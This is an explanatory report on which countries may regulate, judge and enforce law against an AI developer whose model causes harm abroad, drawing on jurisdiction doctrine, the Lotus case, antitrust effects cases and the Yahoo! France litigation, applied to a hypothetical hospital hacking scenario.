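# Which countries can regulate an AI model that causes harm worldwide

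## What jurisdiction over an AI model means

Jurisdiction is a country's legal authority over people, property and conduct. Borders usually settle who has it, so French police and courts deal with a burglary in Lyon. Borders are a poorer guide for an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, because one company may train the model in one country, run it on computers in several others and sell access almost everywhere. When someone uses it to cause harm, the people and machines involved may be in five or six countries. Each country may want to punish the user, make the developer change the model or shut the service off, and international law often gives several of them the right to try.

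The most capable models of their time, which lawmakers call frontier models, come mostly from the United States and China. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of such models. Each has to govern models made elsewhere by companies "it cannot license or tax". Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and outside the EU they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. A government that wants to go further has to know which parts of the chain from training to harm its law can reach, and that depends first on some physical facts about models.

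### Where a model is

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips. This process, called training, takes place in data centres, and the law of that location ordinarily governs it. In the EU and most other legal systems, for example, the starting point is that the copyright law of the country where training took place governs the copying of works for training, according to *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (2025), a post from the European Association of Private International Law.

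A developer can copy a model's finished weights to another country, so the model's tie to the place of training does not last. Rättzén, an intellectual property attorney, finds a loophole in the international copyright system because a company can train a model where copying works for training is lawful, then offer it to customers in countries where the same training would have infringed copyright.

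Running a trained model also takes computers, often in different countries from the ones used to train it. Most frontier developers offer hosted access, in which the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then read requests, refuse them, close an account, turn away users who appear to be in a given country (geoblocking) or switch the model off. Anyone with power over the developer can make it do these things. The US government used that power in June 2026 to take two of the American developer Anthropic's models offline. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, draws the lesson that customers of a hosted model can lose it at any time by administrative order, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy.

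When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. People can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on new data. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that someone can do this without knowing how the model was built, and without the developer knowing how or why it is being altered. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform around it can survive. Copies run on private computers lack those platform controls.

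A model's developer, fine-tuner, operator and user may be four different parties in four different countries. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the links that could decide whose law an AI system should follow: where it operates, and where its servers, its developer, deployer or user, and the people it affects are located. The paper leaves open who should choose among these links. For a regulator who wants to hold the developer to account, it matters as much where the developer is incorporated and where it has offices, staff, bank accounts, chips and paying customers.

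Suppose a company has its registered seat, staff and money in country A and trains a model there. It serves the model from a data centre in country B. A user in country C signs up, gets around the model's safeguards and uses it to break into the computer networks of two hospitals, one in country D and one in country E. Both hospitals lose access to their patient records for a week, and patients are harmed. The developer sells access to the model in C and D, but it has never offered the model in E and blocks connections from there. A is the developer's home country, B only hosts the servers, C and D are market countries, and D and E are affected countries.

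### Making rules, judging cases and compelling obedience

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers because different limits apply to each. *Jurisdiction to prescribe* is the authority to make law for certain people, property or conduct, as a parliament does when it requires AI developers to test their models. *Jurisdiction to adjudicate* is the authority to apply law to someone through courts or tribunals. *Jurisdiction to enforce* is the authority to compel compliance by arrest, seizure, blocking or the collection of a fine. The definitions come from the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a 2018 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not binding, but Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, thinks it may be influential abroad, as its predecessor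 was.

Courts have the most freedom. In *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018) defend the chapters they drafted for the Restatement. Customary international law is the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do because they believe they must. They argue that it puts no limit on whom a country's courts may hear civil cases against, apart from immunities such as a foreign state's protection from suit. French courts take cases because the plaintiff is French, German courts because the defendant owns property in Germany unrelated to the dispute, and American courts because someone handed the defendant the papers during a brief visit. Other states refuse to recognise the judgments, but they have not protested that these practices break international law. Ryngaert considers the drafters' position too absolute and argues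 that a court with no real link to a dispute may be intervening unlawfully in another country's affairs.

The disagreement matters little in practice to the hospital in E. Even if a court in E hears its claim and rules against the developer, the hospital can collect only if a court in A enforces the judgment or the developer has assets in E. The hospital might do better to sue in A, since a company's home courts can ordinarily hear claims about harm it caused abroad and may apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. In 2015 an appeal court in The Hague accepted a case against Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills in Nigeria, and in a 2021 judgment on a pipeline leak there, it assessed Shell's liability under Nigerian law.

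Jurisdiction to enforce is the most strictly limited. A country may enforce its law on another state's territory only with that state's consent, a rule that Dodge and colleagues call "strictly territorial". A country can therefore have jurisdiction to prescribe a law but no means of enforcing it. For example, E might have a good claim to pass a law requiring every developer in the world to keep its models from helping with attacks on hospitals, but its police could not enter the developer's office in A without A's consent.

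### The grounds for making a rule

A country needs a ground that other countries accept before it applies its law to a foreign company or a foreign act. The Restatement (Fourth) lists six such grounds.

Territory is the strongest basis for jurisdiction. A country may regulate the people, property and conduct within its borders, whatever their nationality. Some acts touch two territories. The usual example is a shooting across a border, which begins where the gunman stands and is complete where the victim falls. Both countries may treat the killing as a crime on their own soil. Similarly, the attack on the hospitals begins at a keyboard in C and is complete when the networks fail in D and E.

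Under the effects doctrine, a country can regulate an act that took place entirely elsewhere, as long as the results occur in its territory. Under the Restatement (Fourth), quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page of an open legal casebook, a state may make law for "conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory". The 1987 edition, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, also covered conduct intended to have such an effect. Jurisdiction based on effects differs little from jurisdiction based on territory when the harm is itself part of the offence, as a death is part of manslaughter. The difference is much larger for the developer in the example. Its decision to release a model with weak safeguards was complete in A, so D and E need the effects doctrine if they want to regulate that decision. Competition authorities and courts have disputed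 for decades how direct, large and foreseeable the effect must be.

A country can regulate its own people and companies wherever they act, based on their nationality. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so that country could regulate an AI developer even if the developer had done all its training abroad.

Two further grounds let a country protect its own interests against foreigners abroad, but both give D and E weaker claims. The protective principle covers conduct that threatens a state's security or a few other fundamental interests, with espionage and counterfeiting currency as the standard cases. A hostile government's attack on the whole hospital system might qualify, but ordinary extortion of one hospital probably would not. A country can also base a claim on the victim's nationality. French criminal law, for example, covers some serious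 crimes against French citizens anywhere. States have long disputed how far this ground extends, and using it to write safety rules for a foreign software company would stretch it considerably.

Finally, any state may legislate against a short list of crimes, such as genocide, piracy, torture and war crimes, even if it has no connection to them. This is called universal jurisdiction. The list does not include breaking into a computer or releasing a dangerous AI model.

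### The *Lotus* judgment

The modern argument about these grounds goes back to 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish steamer *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas. The Turkish ship sank, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, its officer of the watch, and prosecuted him together with the Turkish captain. Demons spent thirty-nine days in custody before he was granted bail, and a Turkish court then convicted him. France and Turkey took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

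France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey argued that it was free to prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), the Court sided with Turkey. It held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a special rule permits it. But when a state makes laws or tries cases within its own territory about events abroad, international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion", limited only by particular prohibitions.

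The judges then found no specific prohibition. The offence had taken effect on the Turkish ship, which for this purpose counted as Turkish territory. Courts in many countries already treated an offence as committed on their own territory if one of its elements, especially its effects, occurred there. The Court did not decide whether the victims' nationality alone would have been enough for jurisdiction.

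States later reversed the result for ships through treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, under which only the flag state of the accused's ship or the accused's own country may prosecute after a collision on the high seas. Few people now defend the judgment's broad idea that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Serdy (2026) defends the decision on the narrower ground that Turkey had jurisdiction because an element of the offence occurred on its ship, and that France had jurisdiction as well. That reasoning has lasted. After Italian military guards on an Italian merchant ship shot and killed two Indian fishermen, an arbitral tribunal found in 2020 that India had jurisdiction alongside Italy. Serdy considers such overlap an unavoidable result of dividing the land among states, and thinks the practical task is to keep it within reasonable bounds.

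The facts of the arrest matter for AI as much as the doctrine does. Turkey could act on its claim because Demons sailed into its port. D and E may have as good a claim against the developer in A, but the developer can stay out of their reach by keeping its people and money out of their territory. An executive who changes planes in D risks arrest, as Demons did.

### The genuine connection test and its critics

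Customary law on lawmaking has since moved away from the discretion that the *Lotus* judges described. Dodge and colleagues find that states now accept that a country must have a "genuine connection" to whatever it seeks to regulate, and the Restatement (Fourth) adopts that test. Usually one of the six grounds supplies the connection. Ryngaert notes that the test also leaves room for new kinds of connection if enough states come to accept them. A country might one day claim authority over a model because the developer trained it on the medical records of that country's citizens, and the wording of the test would not rule that out.

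Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define the term further. Their wording leaves the impression that any territorial link will do, although some links are very weak. His example is a dollar payment between foreign parties that merely passes through an American bank account. Country B's link is similarly weak if the developer's requests pass through its data centre for a second or two and nobody in B is otherwise involved.

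A second difficulty arises when several countries each have a genuine connection. The 1987 Restatement required a country with a valid ground for jurisdiction to refrain from using it if doing so would be unreasonable given other countries' interests, and the drafters regarded this as international law. Their successors treat such restraint as comity, the respect that American courts may show other countries when they interpret American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that state practice never supported a customary rule of reasonableness. He would instead base the limit on general principles of law, including proportionality and the prohibition on abusing a right. Unless courts adopt that proposal, customary law does not rank A, C, D and E when their demands on the developer conflict.

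A minority view would narrow the grounds for jurisdiction, based on the right of peoples to self-determination, which both of the main UN human rights covenants recognize. If a people has the right to choose the laws it lives under, a foreign legislature that regulates what they do in their own country takes that choice away, however good the law is. Under this view, a rule needs both a genuine connection and the acceptance of the people who must obey it, either because their own state made it or because it repeats a norm they took on by treaty or custom. Nationality and universal jurisdiction mostly meet this test, while effects, the protective principle and the nationality of the victim often do not. For example, the EU could forbid companies in Europe to send personal data abroad, but it could not tell foreign companies how to handle Europeans' data on foreign soil.

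This argument has a historical basis, since colonial powers used extraterritorial law to rule others, and in practice a handful of strong states still do most of the legislating for foreigners. But in the hospital example, the people of E also had no say in A's rules on AI safety, and they suffer the consequences of those rules. Self-determination alone cannot justify protecting A's people from E's law while leaving E's people exposed to A's choices. State practice also weighs against the argument, as the United States, the EU, Brazil, China and India all apply their competition law to foreign conduct because of its effects at home.

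### Who can do what in the example

Under the broader view, which most states follow, all five countries can make some rule relevant to the attack, but their power to enforce such rules varies far more.

| Country | Link to the case | Grounds for making rules | What it can enforce alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer's seat, staff and money; training | Territory and nationality, over the developer | Fines, seizures and arrests; an order to change or withdraw the hosted model everywhere |
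| B | Servers | Territory, over the servers and their operator | Seizure or shutdown of the servers, until the developer moves the service elsewhere |
| C | User; paying customers | Territory over the attack, which begins there, and over local sales; nationality if the user is a citizen | Arrest of the user; blocking of the service; seizure of the developer's local assets |
| D | Harmed hospital; paying customers | Territory over the attack, which is complete there, and over local sales; effects, over the developer's choices; more doubtfully, nationality of the victims and the protective principle | Blocking of the service; seizure of local assets; arrest of anyone who enters |
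| E | Harmed hospital; no customers | The same as D, without local sales | Arrest of anyone who enters; seizure of local assets, if there are any |

D and E suffered the same harm and have nearly the same right to make rules, but D can also close its market to the developer. A developer that wants to keep its customers in D may obey an order that D could not enforce in A. The EU relies on this in its AI Act, under which a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the European market. E has to ask other countries for help, either by requesting the user's extradition from C or by asking a court in A to recognise a judgment, and each country decides under its own law.

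If the developer had published the weights, the user in C could run the model at home. B would then have no basis for jurisdiction, because no server there would handle the requests. There would be no user account to close, and D would have no service to block. A could still punish the developer for the release and forbid the next one, but an order to withdraw the model would not disable copies already downloaded. Each country would be left to act against individual users and the websites that host copies.

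Some governments value open weights for this reason. They treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance in case Washington cuts off their access to American models, although *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that Beijing could also restrict its companies' future models.

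## Cartels and mergers: how effects became a ground for jurisdiction

The effects doctrine took its present form in competition (antitrust) law. A cartel is an agreement among rival firms to raise prices or limit output, and its members can sign it in one country and profit from it in another. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, to acts in foreign countries. Under that rule a cartel could avoid American law by meeting abroad. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, treat what followed as a standard pattern in which companies move their conduct out of reach and governments respond by extending their laws beyond their borders. They expect the same with AI, since a company can supply a digital service from almost anywhere.

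The judges in these cases were interpreting competition statutes, and no court has to apply their tests to AI. But the cases are still the fullest record of how countries justify regulating foreign companies for harm within their own borders.

### The American cases

In 1931 French, German, Swiss, British and Canadian aluminium producers set up a Swiss company, the Alliance, to limit each member's production. From 1936 members that exceeded their quotas paid a royalty that rose with the excess, and the members agreed that metal shipped to the United States would count towards the quotas. The US government sued, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. The court found that Alcoa, the American producer, had not joined the cartel, but held that the Canadian member, Aluminum Limited, had broken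 the Sherman Act even though it had made the agreement abroad.

Under Judge Learned Hand's test, a foreign agreement was unlawful if its members intended it to affect American imports and it did affect them. Hand thought an unintended effect was not enough, because almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America "may have repercussions in the United States", and Congress could not have meant to forbid every such cut. He left open whether the Act covered an intended effect that never came about, and assumed for the sake of argument that it did not.

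The second part was hard to prove. Average yearly imports had roughly doubled, from about 15 to 33 million pounds, but American production had grown faster, so imports fell from 15.6 to 12.6 percent of domestic output. Hand drew no conclusion from either figure. He held that once the government had proved intent, Limited had to prove that the quotas had made no difference, since the cartel's members had better access to the facts.

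In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court described this approach as well established, with the added condition that the effect be substantial. Nineteen US states and many private plaintiffs had sued, alleging that American insurers and London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had conspired to drive certain kinds of cover, including pollution cover, off the American market. The London firms conceded that the Sherman Act could reach them, but asked the Court to decline to exercise jurisdiction out of comity because Britain had its own regulations for the reinsurance market and allowed what they had done. The British government supported them.

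Five of the nine justices refused. They held that comity could matter only if there was a "true conflict" between American and British law, and that no such conflict exists when a firm can obey both. British law permitted the alleged agreements but did not require them, so the firms could have obeyed both laws by not making them.

Justice Scalia, writing for the other four, would have weighed a list of factors, such as where the conduct took place and how much each country cared about regulating it, and he thought they clearly favoured Britain. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2023) points out that he quoted the parts of the factors that favoured Britain but omitted those that favoured the United States, including the one about effects. He later gave up this kind of balancing. On the blog's reading, the majority excuses a firm only when foreign law compels the conduct.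 An appeal court went further when it dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese vitamin C producers because Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices. The blog argues that this decision was a misreading, partly because nobody had shown that the producers faced severe penalties at home for refusing.

Congress had meanwhile written its own version of the effects test in the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. Under that Act, the Sherman Act applies to foreign trade other than imports only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic trade, imports or exporters, and that effect gives rise to the claim.

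The last condition decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd v. Empagran S.A.* (2004). A group of mostly European manufacturers had fixed vitamin prices worldwide. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they paid more than $900 million in American criminal fines, over $2 billion to settle nearly all the other American civil claims, and large fines in the EU and Canada. Companies from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine, which had bought their vitamins outside the United States, sued in an American court. The Supreme Court assumed that the overcharge abroad was independent of the overcharge in the United States, and on that basis held that these companies could not sue under the Sherman Act, although buyers in the United States could.

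Justice Breyer reasoned that the United States can reasonably interfere with other countries' regulation to remedy American injuries, but that when the injury is foreign, the interference is just as great and the justification much weaker. He also rejected weighing each case separately as too complex to work.

### The European cases

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, at first avoided deciding whether effects alone could justify jurisdiction. In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), known as *Wood Pulp*, Finnish, American and Canadian wood pulp producers had coordinated the prices they charged customers in the European Community, the EU's forerunner. The European Commission, which enforces the Community's competition law, had fined them. The producers argued that international law did not let the Community punish conduct abroad merely because it had economic effects in the Community.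 The Court distinguished making an agreement from carrying it out, and held that the place where it was carried out was decisive, since otherwise a cartel could escape the law by choosing where to meet. The producers had carried out their agreement in the Community by selling to buyers there at the agreed prices. It made no difference whether they had a branch or an agent there. The Court could therefore treat this as ordinary territorial jurisdiction.

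The American producers pointed out that a US statute of 1918 exempted export cartels from American antitrust law. The judges answered that the statute allowed export cartels but did not require anyone to form one. The Supreme Court gave the London reinsurers the same answer five years later.

The idea of conduct carried out in Europe was harder to apply to mergers. Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, a British one, planned to combine their platinum mines in South Africa, which would have reduced the number of main South African suppliers from three to two. The South African competition authority had no objection, and the South African government told the European Commission that two evenly matched producers could be better than one dominant one. The Commission prohibited the merger in April 1996. Within a month, Lonrho told Gencor that it would not extend the deadline for completing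 the deal.

Gencor challenged the prohibition anyway, noting that western Europe bought only about a fifth of the world's platinum, while Japan bought about half. In *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, held that international law allows the Community to control a foreign merger if it is foreseeable that the merger will have an "immediate and substantial effect" there. The Community could protect its own market even if the merger also harmed other countries. The court again found no conflict with South African law, because South Africa had cleared the merger but had not required it.

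The European Court of Justice accepted this test, called the qualified effects test, for the first time in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), according to Competition Bulletin (2017). The Commission had fined Intel, the American chipmaker, more than a billion dollars for using rebates and payments to keep its main rival out of computers. Some of the deals were with Lenovo, a Chinese manufacturer. According to Quimbee's *Intel Corp. v. European Commission*, the two companies made these agreements in China, for chips that Intel produced in Taiwan and delivered in China. Intel objected that the agreements covered few products and had a negligible effect in Europe. The judges replied that the Commission could look at Intel's conduct as a whole, including the other deals in the same strategy, and that probable effects were enough. The law firm Linklaters (2017) concluded that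 the threshold is very low. Intel lost on jurisdiction but won a new hearing on whether the rebates harmed competition, and in 2022 the lower court annulled the fine. The Commission later imposed a smaller fine for part of the conduct.

### A remedy that covers every country at once

In October 2000 General Electric agreed to buy Honeywell, another American company, for more than $40 billion. The US Department of Justice cleared the deal in May 2001, on condition that the companies sell a helicopter engine business and open some engine servicing to competitors. Two months later the European Commission prohibited the deal, fearing that GE would offer its aircraft engines, leasing and finance together with Honeywell's cockpit electronics in packages that rivals could not match. American officials publicly attacked the decision. In 2005 the EU's lower court rejected part of the Commission's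 reasoning but upheld the prohibition on other grounds.

GE gave up the purchase. It could not merge with Honeywell everywhere except Europe, and it could not ignore the Commission, because it had large sales in Europe and the Commission could fine a company up to a tenth of its worldwide turnover. The European refusal therefore ended the merger in the United States too, although American regulators had approved it. When a remedy cannot vary by country, the strictest regulator with enough power over the company decides the outcome.

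Whether the same happens with AI depends on what a regulator orders. A developer that controls a hosted model can give customers in one country a version with stricter safeguards, or stop serving them, without changing access for anyone else. An order not to publish a model's weights is closer to the GE case. Anyone can copy published weights across borders, so a developer that obeys one country's order has to withhold the weights everywhere. An order to halt a training run also affects every country where the company would have sold the model.

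The true conflict test adds to this effect. If A permits the release of a model and D forbids it, the developer can obey both by not releasing it, so under *Hartford Fire* there is no conflict and D has no reason to hold back. A's decision to allow the release does not matter, just as Britain's decision to leave the reinsurers alone did not matter in that case. A conflict arises only when one country requires what another forbids. That could happen if D ordered the developer to hand over a model's weights for testing and A's export controls prohibited sending them abroad.

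### The tests applied to the AI developer

In the hospital example, the user in C attacked one hospital in D, where the developer sold access, and another in E, where the developer had blocked users. A, B and C can rely on territory or nationality, so only D and E need the effects tests to support their claim to regulate the release of a model with weak safeguards.

| Test | D: sales and a harmed hospital | E: a harmed hospital and no sales |
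|---|---|---|
| Effect both intended and produced (US, 1945) | The user meets it; the developer does not, as it intended no attack | The same, and the block on users in E is further evidence against intent |
| Direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect (US, 1982) | Foreseeable if the developer's tests had shown the danger; "direct" is open to dispute | The same |
| Carried out in the territory (EU, 1988) | Satisfied for the version on sale in D | Not satisfied |
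| Foreseeable, immediate and substantial effect (EU, 1999 and 2017) | Arguable, and the threshold is low | Arguable, and the threshold is low |

The 1988 test gives D a firm but narrow claim to set conditions for the model the developer sells there. If the developer responds by releasing a safer version only in D, the user in C still has the less safe version and can use it to attack the hospital in D. To regulate the version sold in C, D has to rely on its effects in D. The reasoning in *Intel* would help D, since a court could treat sales in C and D as parts of one worldwide release, much as the judges treated the Chinese contracts as part of one strategy.

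The word "direct" is a greater obstacle for both countries, and American appeals courts have disagreed about what it means. In a 2004 case about tomato seeds, the Ninth Circuit held that an effect is direct only if it is an immediate consequence of the conduct. The Seventh Circuit required only a reasonably close causal link in a 2012 case about a potash cartel.

On the first reading, the developer has a good defence, because a stranger chose to commit a crime and got around the safeguards before anyone was harmed. On the second reading, a court could ask whether the attack was the kind of harm that made the release dangerous. The answer would probably be yes if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could break into hospital networks and the developer released it with safeguards that were easy to get around.

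The second reading suits AI better. Misuse always involves a user's decision, so under the first reading, misuse alone would not let any country regulate a foreign developer's safeguards. The comparison with cartels is still imperfect, because wholesalers who pay a cartel's price can be expected to pass it on to their customers, whereas few of a model's users will attack a hospital. But a developer with many millions of users can be nearly certain that some will try something similar, even if it cannot tell which.

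How the developer supplies the model also matters. If the developer hosts the model, its computers answer each of the attacker's requests during the attack, so its service takes part in the intrusion and the developer could have stopped it. If the developer released the weights, its last act was that release, perhaps months before the attack. Its causal link to the harm is then weaker, but it has also given up its means of preventing the harm.

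### Risk before any harm

Suppose that nobody has attacked a hospital yet, but D learns that the developer's tests show the model could help someone do it. The American cartel tests would not help D much, because *Hartford Fire* concerned conduct that was meant to produce a substantial effect and "did in fact produce" one. Shifting the burden of proof, as Hand did, would suit AI in one respect, because a developer knows far more about its model than a foreign regulator does. But Hand shifted it only after the government had proved that the cartel intended the effect, so his approach would not help D either.

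Merger law offers D more, because merger regulators have to act on forecasts. Gencor argued that any harm to Europe depended on what the remaining platinum producers might later choose to do. Even the Commission expected them to dominate the market only in the medium term, once Russia had used up its stocks. The Court of First Instance replied that the merger would immediately create conditions in which abuses were "not only possible but economically rational", and it counted that change as an effect whether or not an abuse ever followed. In *Intel* the higher court also accepted probable effects, but its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had raised an objection. Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's Judgment in Intel* (2017) reports his view that the lower court had failed to assess whether the Lenovo agreements were capable of producing an immediate and substantial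 effect in Europe.

D could make the same argument about the release of a model. If one determined person can now carry out an attack that used to take a skilled team, hospitals in D are more exposed from the day of release, and that exposure is an effect within D's territory. The argument has two weak points. In *Gencor*, the firms that might abuse their position were the merging companies and their largest rival, whereas the people who might attack a hospital have no tie to the developer. The change in the platinum market was also easy to see. To show a similar change, D would need test results showing what an unskilled person can do with the model that they could not do with models already available. If an open-weight model with the same abilities is already in circulation, the effect of one more release may not be substantial.

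A regulator often cannot tell whether it has jurisdiction until it has seen the evidence. Merger law also addresses this problem, by requiring companies above a certain size to notify the Commission of a merger before they complete it. The judges in *Gencor* held that this duty did not settle whether the Commission had the power to decide on a merger, but let the Commission find out whether it had that power. D could similarly require a foreign developer to submit its test results before release, and then decide whether the expected effect in D justified further demands. The duty would still need a link to D, such as planned sales there.

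### One country's share of a worldwide harm

*Empagran* limits whose losses a country's law can compensate. If D followed its reasoning, the hospital in D could claim for its losses under D's AI safety law, but the hospital in E could not, because neither loss caused the other, even though one attack harmed both hospitals. The hospital in E might be able to claim if the attacker had broken into it with passwords stolen from the hospital in D, because the harm in E would then have resulted from the harm in D.

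The vitamin buyers made this kind of argument when the case went back to the appeal court. They said the cartel could not have kept prices high abroad without also keeping them high in the United States, since traders would otherwise have bought vitamins in the United States and resold them elsewhere. In 2005 the court rejected this link as too remote, holding that a foreign buyer had to show that the American effect was the proximate cause of its loss.

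Limiting each country's claims to its own harm weakens deterrence. Say the attack costs each of the two hospitals $10 million, and the developer could have prevented it by spending $15 million on better safeguards. That spending would have been worthwhile because it would have prevented $20 million in losses. But if only the hospital in D can recover its losses, the developer expects to pay $10 million and has no financial reason to spend $15 million. The developer faces the full cost only if every affected country can enforce its own claims.

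The vitamin buyers argued that cartels would not be deterred enough if foreign victims could not sue. The Supreme Court was not persuaded, because the competition agencies argued that such lawsuits would weaken deterrence. The agencies feared that firms would stop confessing to cartels in exchange for leniency if a confession exposed them to lawsuits from buyers all over the world.

Breyer asked why American law should replace the decisions of Canada, Britain or Japan about how to protect their own customers. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) discusses criticism by the legal scholar Ralf Michaels, who observes that the actual plaintiffs came from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine, which had no effective antitrust remedies. All the defendants were from developed countries, and only developed countries' governments filed briefs supporting them. In Michaels's view, the Court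 protected companies from rich countries against the customers they had overcharged in poorer ones. E could be in the same position as Ecuador, because a country without AI legislation or paying customers has little chance of making a foreign developer pay.

*Empagran* concerns compensation under one statute, though, and leaves public enforcement largely unaffected. Even Hoffmann-La Roche accepted in its reply brief that the US government could prosecute a cartel that affected American trade, or ask a court to stop it, wherever the cartel operated. An order to stop can also protect people outside the country that issues it. If D orders the developer to fix the safeguard that failed, and the developer changes the model for everyone, the hospital in E benefits without having a claim of its own.

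### Too many claims

Hand had already seen the problem with basing jurisdiction on any repercussion at all. Most countries trade with each other, so each could claim a say over every business decision in the others. The objection is stronger for AI. Someone anywhere in the world could use a model to attack computers in any country connected to the internet, so almost every country could claim that the release of almost any capable model has a foreseeable effect on it. Lancieri and colleagues write that when a company is subject to several extraterritorial regimes at once, its duties overlap and often conflict, and it cannot escape them by moving. If the burden is heavy enough, the company may withdraw from some markets.

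Comity has become a poor filter for weak claims of jurisdiction, although defenders of the effects doctrine argue that comity and thresholds remove them. In *Hartford Fire*, the US Supreme Court limited comity to cases in which a company cannot obey both countries' laws. In *Empagran*, it rejected case-by-case weighing, which the Restatement (Fourth) no longer requires. The Court replaced that weighing with a clear rule that excludes claims for independent foreign harm, but the rule does not reduce the number of countries that can claim jurisdiction over harm in their own territory.

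Thresholds protect companies better when a legislature sets them as numbers in advance. The merger regulation in *Gencor* applied only if the companies had combined worldwide sales of more than 5 billion ECU, the unit that preceded the euro, and at least two of them each had sales of more than 250 million ECU in the Community. A company can check these figures before signing a deal. Words like "substantial" give much less protection, and Intel argued unsuccessfully that its Chinese contracts barely affected Europe.

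An AI law could use a similar threshold, such as a minimum number of local users or amount of local revenue. This would spare developers from answering to every country. It would also exclude E, whose hospital lost its records for a week but which has no users or revenue. A threshold based on harm, such as the number of patients affected, would include E, but only after an attack.

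## Yahoo!, Google and X: how far one country's order can reach online

Unlike the GE merger, a website can vary by country, because the company running it can show a page in one place and hide it in another. Since 2000, courts have had to decide whether an order against a foreign internet company should cover what people see only in the court's own country or everywhere.

### The French order against Yahoo!

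In 2000, some users of an auction site run by the American company Yahoo! were selling Nazi memorabilia. Displaying such objects is an offence in France. The French anti-racism group LICRA and the French Union of Jewish Students sued in Paris, and in May a judge ordered Yahoo! to make the auctions impossible to reach. The court's experts interpreted the order as applying to French users and anyone connecting from France.

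Yahoo! objected that it ran the site mainly for Americans, on American servers, and that the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, would prevent enforcement in the United States. The County Court of Paris rejected these arguments in its *Interim Court Order* (2000). It found that showing the objects in France broke French criminal law and harmed the associations there, and that Yahoo! knew it was dealing with people in France because it showed them advertisements in French. The court also held that difficulty in enforcing the order abroad was no reason to decline the case.

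Yahoo! also argued that it could not reliably tell which users were in France. The court put the question to three experts, including Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. They looked at whether users could be located by the numerical address that every connected computer uses. The French association of internet providers told them that about 79 percent of its members' connections had addresses recognisable as French, and a survey had found that 87 percent of home users in France used one of those providers. Multiplying the two figures gives 69 percent, and the experts estimated that Yahoo! could correctly place about 70 percent of users in France. Most of the others were customers of multinational providers such as AOL, whose French subscribers appeared to be in Virginia.

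Two of the experts thought Yahoo! could block nearly 90 percent of French users if it also asked users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. Cerf disagreed, because users could lie and a French order would lead Yahoo! to question people all over the world. The judge sided with the other two. He added that Yahoo! would learn the delivery address of anything it sold, and that it already banned auctions of human organs, drugs and live animals. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay.

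Yahoo! asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did so on First Amendment grounds in *Yahoo!, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme* (2001). In 2004, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, reversed that decision because it found no jurisdiction over the French associations. Eleven judges of the same court reheard the appeal in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme* (2006). Eight of them found jurisdiction, but three of those eight considered the dispute premature because nobody had tried to collect the penalty. As Opinio Juris explained in *Ninth Circuit En Banc Dismisses Yahoo! Case* (2006), these three and the three judges who found no jurisdiction together formed a majority for dismissal, which left Yahoo! without an American ruling in its favour.

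Yahoo! had banned items associated with Nazism from its auctions for all users early in 2001, within the three months the French court had allowed. The company insisted that the French orders had nothing to do with the ban, according to a law journal note, *Yahoo! v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme* (2006), but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *UEJF and LICRA v Yahoo! Inc and Yahoo! France* presents it as a result of the order. The timing favours the UN's account. Yahoo! also had a subsidiary in Paris, so a French penalty could affect it outside the United States.

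### Publishers and search engines

Media groups that supported Yahoo! feared that every website would have to obey the strictest law in the world. Their brief warned that companies would have to restrict speech to the "lowest common denominator", as quoted in *Court throws out Yahoo case over French Web restrictions* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006).

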